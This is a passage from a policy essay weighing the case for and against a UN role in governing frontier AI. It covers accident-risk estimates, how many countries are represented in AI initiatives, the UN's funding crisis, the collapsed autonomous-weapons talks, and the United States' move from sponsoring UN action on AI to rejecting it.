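Wide coverage becomes more valuable if the technology spreads. If the combined risk from the other eight countries tripled to 6%, an agreement between the United States and China would leave a total risk of about 10%, while extending the rules to everyone would lower it to about 6%. How likely the technology is to spread depends on two opposing trends. Older capabilities keep getting cheaper, but the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers has been doubling every year, so few can build the newest models. The Advisory Body noted the same paradox and called the expensive,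 advanced systems "arguably the most important to control". It also thought that any outright bans on some uses of AI, like those on human cloning, would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring.

A pact between two states might therefore be enough for the newest models but fail a few years later, once many others can build equally dangerous ones. Governments that expect this have a reason to start on wider rules early, because institutions take years to build. For now, concern about accidents supports international rules, especially rules that the United States and China accept, much more than it supports a body of 193 members.

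### Premise 4: people should have a say in rules that affect them

Political philosophers use the term "all-affected principle" for the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Guterres put it most forcefully when he opened the Geneva dialogue, saying that somebody was running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In New Delhi in February, he had said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", or by a few billionaires (UN India, 2026). At the launch of the panel's report, he also warned that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and people will have over the outcome (UN News, 2026).

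In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, similarly blamed concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests for largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, and called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach". Oweke, who describes AI as a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many", makes the point from the position of a government that buys it. Accountability matters most to such a government when it starts to use a system, but by then it has had little influence over how the developer built it.

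The most quoted evidence is the Advisory Body's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. They were very unevenly distributed:

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
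| Africa | 54 | 48 |

This count is out of date. The Advisory Body did not name the 118 countries, but a list reconstructed from the membership of the seven initiatives matches its total for every region. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, three more than the first published list. Of these 90, 29 are among the 118. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the signatories of the Paris statement, which include two more of the 118, Djibouti and Thailand. That leaves 87 countries.

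China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) lowers the number further. Brunei, Dominica, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, none of which had endorsed either summit text, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That leaves at most 82 countries in none of these initiatives, and probably fewer, since WAICO had 38 signatories by August. The UN's panel nevertheless repeated the figure of 118 in July 2026, in the present tense, and attributed it to the UN's trade and development agency.

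Even a correct count is weak evidence of influence. Bangladesh endorsed the New Delhi declaration but may have had no say in its wording. The original count also left out the UN's own texts, which every member had a chance to negotiate, and states that took part only through the European Union or the African Union.

The initiatives' agendas are better evidence that exclusion matters. The Advisory Body found that the initiatives paid little attention to subjects that matter greatly to the missing regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. It argued that "equity demands that more voices play meaningful roles" in decisions about governing AI.

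The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it needs limits. Decisions by the American central bank affect borrowers in Kenya, yet hardly anyone thinks Kenya should have a vote on them. The claim to a say is stronger when a decision could gravely harm people who have not agreed to the risk, as may be the case with frontier AI, than when a country merely dislikes a company's terms of sale. A say can also mean a right to be heard, which is much less than a vote or a veto.

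A more awkward objection is that the UN represents governments, including some that allow their own citizens no say. Tuvalu also has the same vote in the General Assembly as India. Supporters can reply that the UN stands for human rights law as well as for majorities of states. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the UN as a leading force for AI governance based on human rights. They cite a 2021 report by the UN's human rights office, which recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. They are not neutral, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged the Advisory Body to propose an international panel. But the Advisory Body's own consultations found that, of its five principles, basing AI governance on the Charter and human rights had the strongest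 support, including among companies.

This is only a partial answer, because human rights law limits what governments may do to people but does not let those people help write the rules for AI. The premise supports giving every country a hearing more strongly than it supports giving each an equal vote.

### Premise 5: only a universal body can provide both

The UN is arguably the only body that can offer every state a say, since members of the General Assembly don't need an invitation to take part. A summit can invite 90 countries one year and 30 the next. A state can adopt the OECD's principles, but others have already written them. The Advisory Body accepted that small groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting, and acknowledged that several are open to newcomers, but it doubted that they would admit enough countries quickly enough to keep up with the spread of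 AI.

So far, the UN has given countries a forum to discuss AI but not a say in the rules, because its Global Dialogue in Geneva does not make any. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". Brookings describes it as the first AI forum at which all 193 UN members sat together, although by Stokel-Walker's count 30 of them did not attend.

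The claim about coverage is much weaker, because the two states that matter most have reasons to refuse consent. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home if it wants to. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its confidential models and training methods to outsiders. If so, binding UN rules made today would leave out both countries and, in the calculation above, reduce the yearly risk only from 18% to 17%.

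Supporters can argue for a UN role without claiming that only the UN can fill it. In its comment on the Geneva meeting, Chatham House still wants every nation to have a voice in global standards through the UN. It expects common evaluation methods to help developers in poorer countries in particular, because they could show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for separate certificates. Oweke also worries that governments with incompatible laws may not agree on who is responsible when an AI system does harm abroad. Oweke thinks the UN could at least broker agreements in fields such as health and food security, and at most help to spread enforceable law. The American and Chinese refusals rule out most of the work on enforceable law for now, but the UN could still broker agreements in specific fields.

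The Advisory Body also argued for including countries that disagree with one another because they may see threats that like-minded governments miss, and because regular contact prepares them to cooperate in a crisis. This argument is plausible but hard to test in advance. It supports keeping a universal forum alongside smaller groups, but not giving that forum all the work.

### The separate argument from access to benefits

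Supporters of the UN also argue that it could help poorer countries catch up, since they may miss most of the gains from AI. This argument would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that AI could become "the great equalizer of the 21st century" if people use it well and share it widely, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

The panel distinguishes access to AI, such as a chatbot subscription, from adoption, in which organisations build AI into their daily work. Adoption also takes skills, suitable data and changes in how people do their jobs. Around a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024, for example, and those who did not most often blamed a lack of knowledge and skills. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Language is another obstacle. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build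 and test models for only a small fraction of them, although over 1,000 now have the social and digital foundations for meaningful inclusion.

Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI is meant to help with such problems. In New Delhi he noted that its $3 billion target is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also less than half the $7 billion cost of the hardware for Colossus. The fund could pay for training, data and computing time in many countries, but it could not pay for any of them to develop frontier AI.

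Other donors could pay for the same things. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to its state media, and companies sometimes give away computing time. The UN's advantage is that countries could accept its help without taking sides. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the US State Department had drafted, but not sent, a letter warning 35 partner countries against joining "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but a government that received it might well prefer help from a fund tied to neither side.

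Help with access can also deepen dependence on foreign suppliers, for example if a fund spends its money on computing time from American or Chinese companies. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's plans conflict with its own experts' warning. The UN's scientific panel observes that countries that rely on foreign models and infrastructure may gain access but lose control over standards and safeguards. It suggests that groups of countries pool their data, money, energy and talent. Open-weight models would also help, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot cut off access, but they are harder to protect against misuse.

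The argument supports a UN fund more directly than UN rules for frontier AI, though some proposals link the two. Camelli and de Mooij, for example, outline a single framework with annexes for governments to negotiate. It would combine a common method for evaluating frontier models with fairer access to the technology and more compatible national rules. A country without AI developers could then accept safety rules in return for help.

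A country with no dangerous AI work to restrain has little to offer in this exchange today. If cheaper models let it build or modify powerful systems, its agreement to safety rules will matter much more to the countries that pay for the fund.

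## The case against a UN role

Critics doubt that the UN could keep its side of such an exchange, and some would not want it to. They argue that the UN is too slow, its agreements are weak, it lacks money and expertise, authoritarian governments would shape its rules, and a powerful world regulator would be dangerous whoever ran it. Each objection applies more to some of the six functions of governance than to others, so a critic could accept all five and still want the UN's scientific panel to continue.

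### The UN is slower than the technology

The General Assembly created the UN dialogue on 26 August 2025, and governments first met for it on 6 July 2026, just over ten months later. That is fairly quick for the UN, but AI changed a great deal in the meantime.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four to seven months. In November 2026 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Over 10.3 months, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(10.3/7), or about 2.8, at the slowest of these rates and 2^(10.3/3.6), or about 7.3, at the fastest.

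| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's first meeting to its first report | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Resolution to first dialogue | 10.3 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 7.3 times |
| First dialogue to the earliest likely review of the UN's AI work | 15 | 4.4 times | 13 times | 18 times |

The last row is a projection, and it matters most to the critics. Oweke expects governments to review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. They could then let the dialogue negotiate outcomes, start work on a treaty, or shut both AI bodies down. Any treaty talks would come after the review.

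These figures may overstate how fast AI has improved, but correcting them would hardly affect the table. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easier stretch ends at about half an hour, and the leading systems had passed that point before the Assembly acted.

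A comparison with real work is more damaging. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so task length is growing more slowly in real work than the tests suggest. But even if real work went through only half as many doublings, the tasks would have become 1.7 to 2.7 times longer between the resolution and the dialogue.

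Supporters of the UN can reply that national and regional lawmakers are slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, so the negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. This comparison makes the UN look faster than it is, because setting up a meeting is much easier than passing a law. Still, no legislature keeps up with a technology that by some measures doubles every few months, so anyone who rejects UN rules because they are slow should have similar doubts about national ones.

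The UN can also move quickly when the great powers agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every member state to freeze terrorists' assets and make it a crime to finance terrorism. A treaty does not have to be renegotiated whenever the facts change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them, without ratifying anything new. A duty to report serious AI incidents would also become outdated more slowly than a limit on computing power.

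Companies could also narrow the gap between AI development and oversight by slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to do so until safety work and independent oversight catch up. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

Slowness is a serious problem for setting detailed safety standards and a worse one for responding to incidents, because a warning may be useless after a day. It matters much less for assessing evidence, since a yearly assessment is useful even if somewhat out of date when it appears. The panel also took only three months from its first meeting to its first report.

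### UN agreements tend to be weak

On 21 November 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, governments gave up trying to agree on negotiations for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

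The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, a majority, that supported binding rules on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

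After 13 years of discussion, governments settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it is binding only after it has been drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

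Frontier AI looks like a harder case, because the states with the most advanced technology again have the most to lose from limits on it, and the commercial stakes are far larger. A weak process can also do harm, because a government that wants no rules can respond to demands for them by pointing to the talks. On this view, 13 years of meetings in Geneva were partly a substitute for a treaty.

Some of the weakness comes from the consensus rule, which not every UN body uses. A vote produces a stronger text, but it can't make a reluctant power accept it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined. The United States signed but later announced that it would not ratify.

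A treaty can still change behaviour without the great powers. In 1996 the parties to the same weapons convention agreed only modest restrictions on landmines, so Canada led separate talks that produced a complete ban on anti-personnel mines a year later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but legal trade in these mines nearly stopped for many years. Dozens of countries had made or exported mines, so the ban covered much of the trade even without the largest powers. The precedent is less encouraging for AI, because frontier AI rules that left out the United States and China would cover very little of the computing power.

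The best defence of the UN is that governments would take the same positions in other forums. If the United States will accept only voluntary norms at the UN, it will probably not accept binding ones at the G20 either. A smaller forum could act despite Russia's objections, but not despite those of the United States, where most frontier developers work.

The record on autonomous weapons is therefore strongest as an argument against verification, because inspectors need a binding promise to check, and against mandatory safety standards. It counts little against a scientific report, voluntary technical standards, or the dialogue as a place to compare positions. If governments turn the dialogue into a negotiation, however, the record is a reason to expect little from it.

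### The UN lacks money and expertise

In January 2026 António Guterres warned all 193 members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said there was no cash beyond August. The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) reported that Ramanathan hoped to save the September gathering of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

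The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Yeo (2026) called this the largest reduction ever and said it eliminated 2,900 posts, nearly a fifth of headquarters staffing. According to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026), 3,116 posts had been cut by October, and Guterres proposed cutting another $40.8 million from the 2027 budget.

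Money alone would not give the UN the knowledge it needs. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most people with that expertise work for the developers, which can pay far more than the UN. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had urged governments to cooperate on AI safety but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

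The companies do take some part in the UN's work on AI. An ITU commission on AI that began work in July has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the Security Council invited Altman to brief it in September. But this participation does not give the UN access to models that the companies have not released.

Defenders of the UN point out that its members caused the cash crisis. The United States accounted for about 95% of the unpaid regular-budget dues, according to UN officials cited by the financial controller Jose Navarro in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). It paid $827 million in September but ended the month still owing $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Other members were also late, and by mid-July only 120 of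 the 193 had paid their dues for the year in full, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights at risk* (2026).

A UN accounting rule made the cash shortage worse. When dues arrived late, UN offices could not spend their budgets, and the UN then had to credit the unspent money to its members, including those that had not paid. Navarro cites an estimate of nearly $300 million in such credits for 2026. The General Assembly suspended the rule in the middle of that year.

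This defence settles who is to blame, but the UN would still be short of money to hire inspectors. Its funding formula is a deeper problem. The United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China 20%. If a UN agency for AI used the same formula, the two states whose companies it most needed to inspect would provide 42% of its income, and either could cripple it by paying late.

Donations can fund UN work outside the regular budget. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), nearly three-quarters of all UN funding is already voluntary, and governments increasingly reserve their donations for particular activities. The AI panel relies on a few donors, and its members are unpaid. Its work can therefore continue while the rest of the UN shrinks, though critics already suspect its donors of influencing it.

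Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, suggests in Stokel-Walker's article that the UN should take on only the problems that national governments, regions and industry cannot handle, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This work would need reliable staff at all hours, but a system for passing on warnings would cost much less than inspections, and national institutes could do most of the technical analysis.

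The shortage of money and expertise is most serious for verification. It also affects benefit sharing, since Guterres's proposed AI fund would need almost as much money as the UN's entire regular budget. Assessing evidence costs much less, but even the panel depends on what developers choose to disclose.

### Authoritarian governments could shape the rules

A government that controls its own press and courts might use a universal body to make censorship or surveillance look normal. It could do this through technical standards, without winning a high-profile vote. Whoever sends engineers to the meetings and offers a draft often writes these standards, and few others read the text closely.

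The best-known cases come from the ITU. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including the camera maker Dahua, were helping to write ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. These standards are voluntary, but poorer countries often adopt them as policy because they lack the experts to write their own. The same year Huawei, with the Chinese government's backing, asked the ITU to develop New IP, a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. Critics feared that New IP would make it easier for a state to cut off individual users.

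Russia had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. The General Assembly voted in 2019 to start work on it, despite American and European opposition, and adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. Human rights groups object that it requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

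These efforts also met considerable resistance. European and American delegates opposed New IP, as did the engineers who maintain the existing protocols, and the ITU never adopted it. During the cybercrime talks, Iran tried to remove several human rights safeguards and lost the votes by wide margins. In 2022, the ITU's members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian candidate to lead the organization, by 139 votes to 25.

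Democracies have manipulated technical standards as well. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency promoted a method of generating random numbers for encryption that very probably contained a secret weakness. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies outside the UN, included it in a standard. The weakness became widely known in 2013, when journalists reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Moving AI standards out of the UN would therefore not remove the danger that governments will manipulate them, though it might change which governments could do so.

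Authoritarian states are a minority in the General Assembly, which limits their power there. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, has classed roughly 60 countries as "not free" in recent years. They would need almost 40 more votes for a majority of all members, and about 70 more for the two-thirds that important questions require. They do not always vote together, but many democracies side with them on questions of development or sovereignty.

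Leaving a UN body usually makes this problem worse for the country that leaves. In January 2026 the American government told its agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN entities. The Congressional Research Service reports that many members of Congress worry about China's growing influence at the UN, and that a smaller American role could leave a vacuum for other countries to fill. Countries can also use late or unpaid dues to gain influence. JURIST attributes China's habit of paying months late largely to a wish for control over UN issues, and American officials can use their country's unpaid dues the same way.

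The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees a risk of authoritarian capture in the opposite situation, where a few companies and countries control the most capable AI. Both dangers can exist at once, since a government could weaken human rights language in a UN standard and also buy powerful surveillance systems from a company accountable to no one outside its home country.

Capture is mainly a worry for standards and the texts that governments negotiate. It could also affect the sharing of benefits, since a fund meant for hospitals and schools might pay for police cameras instead. The risk is smaller for the scientific panel. Two of its 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and because its text needs broad agreement, a small group could soften a finding but would struggle to add one.

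### A strong regulator would itself be dangerous

If the UN overcame all these weaknesses and could license or stop any large AI project in the world, some critics would find it more alarming than a weak UN. Immanuel Kant made a version of this argument in 1795 in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He preferred a federation of free states to a single world power, which he thought would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

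People can escape a bad national regulator by moving abroad, and other countries can show that a different policy works better. Neither would be possible under a world regulator. When the 737 MAX proved unsafe, China grounded it before the United States did. A single global authority that shared the American regulator's judgement could have kept it flying everywhere.

The power to inspect and license AI would also be unusually valuable to anyone who misused it. Inspectors could learn how the best models work, and licensing officials could favour their own countries or hold back a rival. If a government took control of an agency with these powers, other states would have few independent AI projects with which to resist it.

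A second version of the argument is that regulation could protect the leading AI companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because it keeps out competitors. Suppose a licence for a frontier model costs $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $25 billion a year, but half for a start-up that takes in $100 million. When Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from newcomers. An agreed slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes could have the same effect, because a company that is ahead when everyone slows down will probably stay ahead.

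No government has seriously offered the UN such powers, and its own High-level Advisory Body did not think the case for an enforcement agency had been made. The objection is still relevant to some proposals, such as a worldwide ban on training runs above a fixed size, because somebody would have to decide which runs count, inspect the data centres and act against violators.

Careful design could reduce the danger. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, for example, would leave the licensing of companies to national regulators. A treaty could also limit inspections to the largest data centres, give companies and states a right of appeal, and expire unless governments renewed it. Stigler's problem is harder to solve through design, but it would help to charge small developers lower fees and to apply the rules only to systems too large for any start-up to afford.

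The case against a strong regulator also depends on what would happen without one. Computing power is already concentrated in the United States, and the panel mentions the "coercive power" of being able to withdraw computing support from other countries. If advanced AI gives a large and lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, the alternative to a world regulator might be one dominant company or state, with no treaty to restrain it. Someone who expects several competitors to stay roughly level has much more reason to fear the regulator.

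This objection applies only to a body that can compel others, so it is relevant to verification and mandatory standards. A panel of unpaid scientists cannot shut down a data centre. A fund could gain some power by attaching conditions to its money, but countries could refuse the money.

### Can the UN be both powerless and a threat?

Many critics describe the UN as both ineffective and a danger to national sovereignty. These criticisms seem hard to reconcile, since an organisation that nearly ran out of money for its annual meeting seems too weak to threaten governments. The American order of January 2026 covered UN entities that Washington considered contrary to its interests, prosperity or "sovereignty", including the UN Democracy Fund, which cannot compel any government to do anything.

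A person can consistently hold both views, because the UN may be too weak to control AI today and still become dangerous if governments give it an inspectorate and a licensing power. The growth of the IAEA's inspection rights offers some precedent. But this is an argument against those particular powers, and it applies to the panel only if the panel makes them more likely.

The two views are also compatible if UN rules restrain some countries more than others. A government that faces independent courts, an opposition and a free press may find it hard to ignore a non-binding promise, while a dictatorship can sign the same text and ignore it. A weak UN could then restrain the states that least need it. It is uncertain whether this applies to AI, because the United States has easily ignored UN texts it dislikes.

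The claim that a single UN activity is currently both irrelevant and a threat is much harder to defend. If nobody pays attention to the panel's reports, they cannot endanger anyone's sovereignty. A critic could answer that the reports influence other governments, which then pass laws that burden American companies. That worry is coherent, but a critic who raises it concedes that the UN has some influence.

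The remedies conflict more seriously than the criticisms do. Majority voting would produce stronger agreements than consensus, but it would make it easier for a bloc of authoritarian states to pass its own text. An agency that could change its safety rules within weeks would need authority to act without asking every government, and people who fear a world regulator want to withhold that authority. Anyone who wants the UN to set binding rules for frontier AI has to say which of these risks to accept. A service that warned every government about an escaped AI agent would avoid most of this dilemma because it would need no power over anyone, only money, engineers and the trust of the companies.

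## Why the United States rejects global governance of AI

A warning service would depend on American cooperation, because most of the companies that would report to it are American. But since 2025, the US government has opposed governing AI through the UN, although it took a very different view a year earlier.

### From sponsor to opponent

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later said it had 120 co-sponsors, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. That December, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, brought AI to the Security Council, at a meeting the United Nations listed as a signature event of the American presidency of the council. He said AI could do enormous good but also threaten international peace and security, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.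 Kariuki, speaking for Britain, thanked the United States for its leadership in governing AI, according to *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

Republicans had also cooperated with other countries on AI. Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an intergovernmental partnership on AI in 2020, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS.

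The second Trump administration changed course in steps. The United States declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. According to CSIS, American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

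In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its strategy for leading the world in AI. The plan criticises international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulation" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, or for coming under the influence of Chinese companies. The criticism covers the OECD and the G7 as well as the UN, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). But the administration did not propose to leave these bodies. The plan recommends that the United States use its position in them to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* points out.

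Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. He argued that overregulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed existential risk, social equity and climate catastrophism among "ideological fixations". The UN launched its dialogue the next day without the United States, which had let the founding resolution pass four weeks earlier.

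Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that governance has to suit the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He complained that the UN dialogue and similar forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise the world had left unrealised for decades. The dialogue's first session was more than four months away, so he can only have been judging its launch and preparations.

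Trump gave a blunter reason in an address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and added, "We're leading now over China by a lot" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He said he did not want to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote that even the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, differed from Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

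The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or constraining it with a "new global governance structure", ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which assumes that the dialogue will continue.

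### The reasons officials give

American officials give four main reasons: sovereignty, innovation, the climate of fear around AI, and Chinese influence. They often combine these reasons in a single speech, but each applies to something different.

The UN's panel and dialogue have no power over national policy, so an objection based on sovereignty has to be about power they might gain later. Kratsios also did not explain in New Delhi how local governance would protect a country from an AI system operated abroad.

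The argument from innovation is mainly about regulation, whoever imposes it. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the public would not trust AI without some safeguards, and he supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. He objected to policy built around speculative risks, and thought such policy would protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy.

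The complaint about fear applies more directly to the existing UN bodies, because their output is discussion and evidence. Kratsios argued that alarm about risk gives officials an excuse to centralise control, which someone could then misuse. This resembles the case against a powerful world regulator, but extends it to the discussions that might lead to one.

The administration takes some frontier risks seriously at home. Brookings describes a June 2026 executive order that sets up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before its release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. American officials therefore accept that their own security agencies should review some models before release, but they have not offered this access to anyone else.

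The complaint about Chinese influence has some basis, since Chinese companies helped write surveillance standards at the ITU. It is prominent in the Action Plan, but Kratsios did not name China in two of the main speeches, at the Security Council in 2025 and in New Delhi.

The administration's conduct also fits this reason badly. A government that wanted to counter China inside international bodies would probably send more diplomats to them. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the aim but points to deep staffing cuts at the State Department, including among people who know these forums well. CSIS concluded from Kratsios's 2025 speech that Washington wanted to minimise the role of international bodies. An article in War on the Rocks argued that this is short-sighted because China gains diplomatically when the United States stands aside, even if China's own engagement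 is mostly for show. Officials may have decided that it is too late to win influence at the UN, which would make staying away more sensible, but the Action Plan recommends taking part.

### What the United States offers instead

The American alternative is largely an export programme, with financing and political declarations attached. In August 2025 Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, told Asian and Pacific governments that the United States wanted to be "the global partner of choice" for AI. The American AI Exports Program is meant to sell whole packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions:

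- The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages it puts together for them.
- The Treasury is launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, and other American agencies will offer financing.
- A new branch of the Peace Corps, the Tech Prosperity Corps, will send technical volunteers to help public services use AI.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will help to develop standards for AI agents.

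This is a serious offer to a country that lacks money and engineers. It overlaps with what Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to do, though American help is tied to American products.

Kratsios presented the exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty" and said of American companies' data centres, "They build it; it's yours." Events four months later made this harder to believe, because they showed that a foreign hospital could own its building and chips and still lose the model that runs on them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. On 1 July, Cameron Kerry of Brookings wrote that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models "scorches its hopes to export American AI".

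Open-weight models avoid this problem, and Kratsios promised that American ones would be available. But many of the most popular are Chinese, and Chatham House noted in 2025 that the Chinese models are an attractive alternative for governments worried about depending on an American supplier.

Pax Silica is the main American alliance in this field. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths, metals used in electronics. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Brookings reports that the State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, with plans for a pilot in Panama's ports to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment.

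At the same summit, the United States and 34 other states signed a statement on AI opportunity, by Brookings' count. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau put the number of supporters at "more than 20", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), though some states may have signed later. Jacob Helberg, who runs the State Department's economic work, told delegates that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" more than through restriction. He wanted them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than try to build every part of the supply chain at home. Landau called AI global governance at the UN and at China's WAICO a "myth".

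The United States had already made a similar declaration with India in February. The two governments promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

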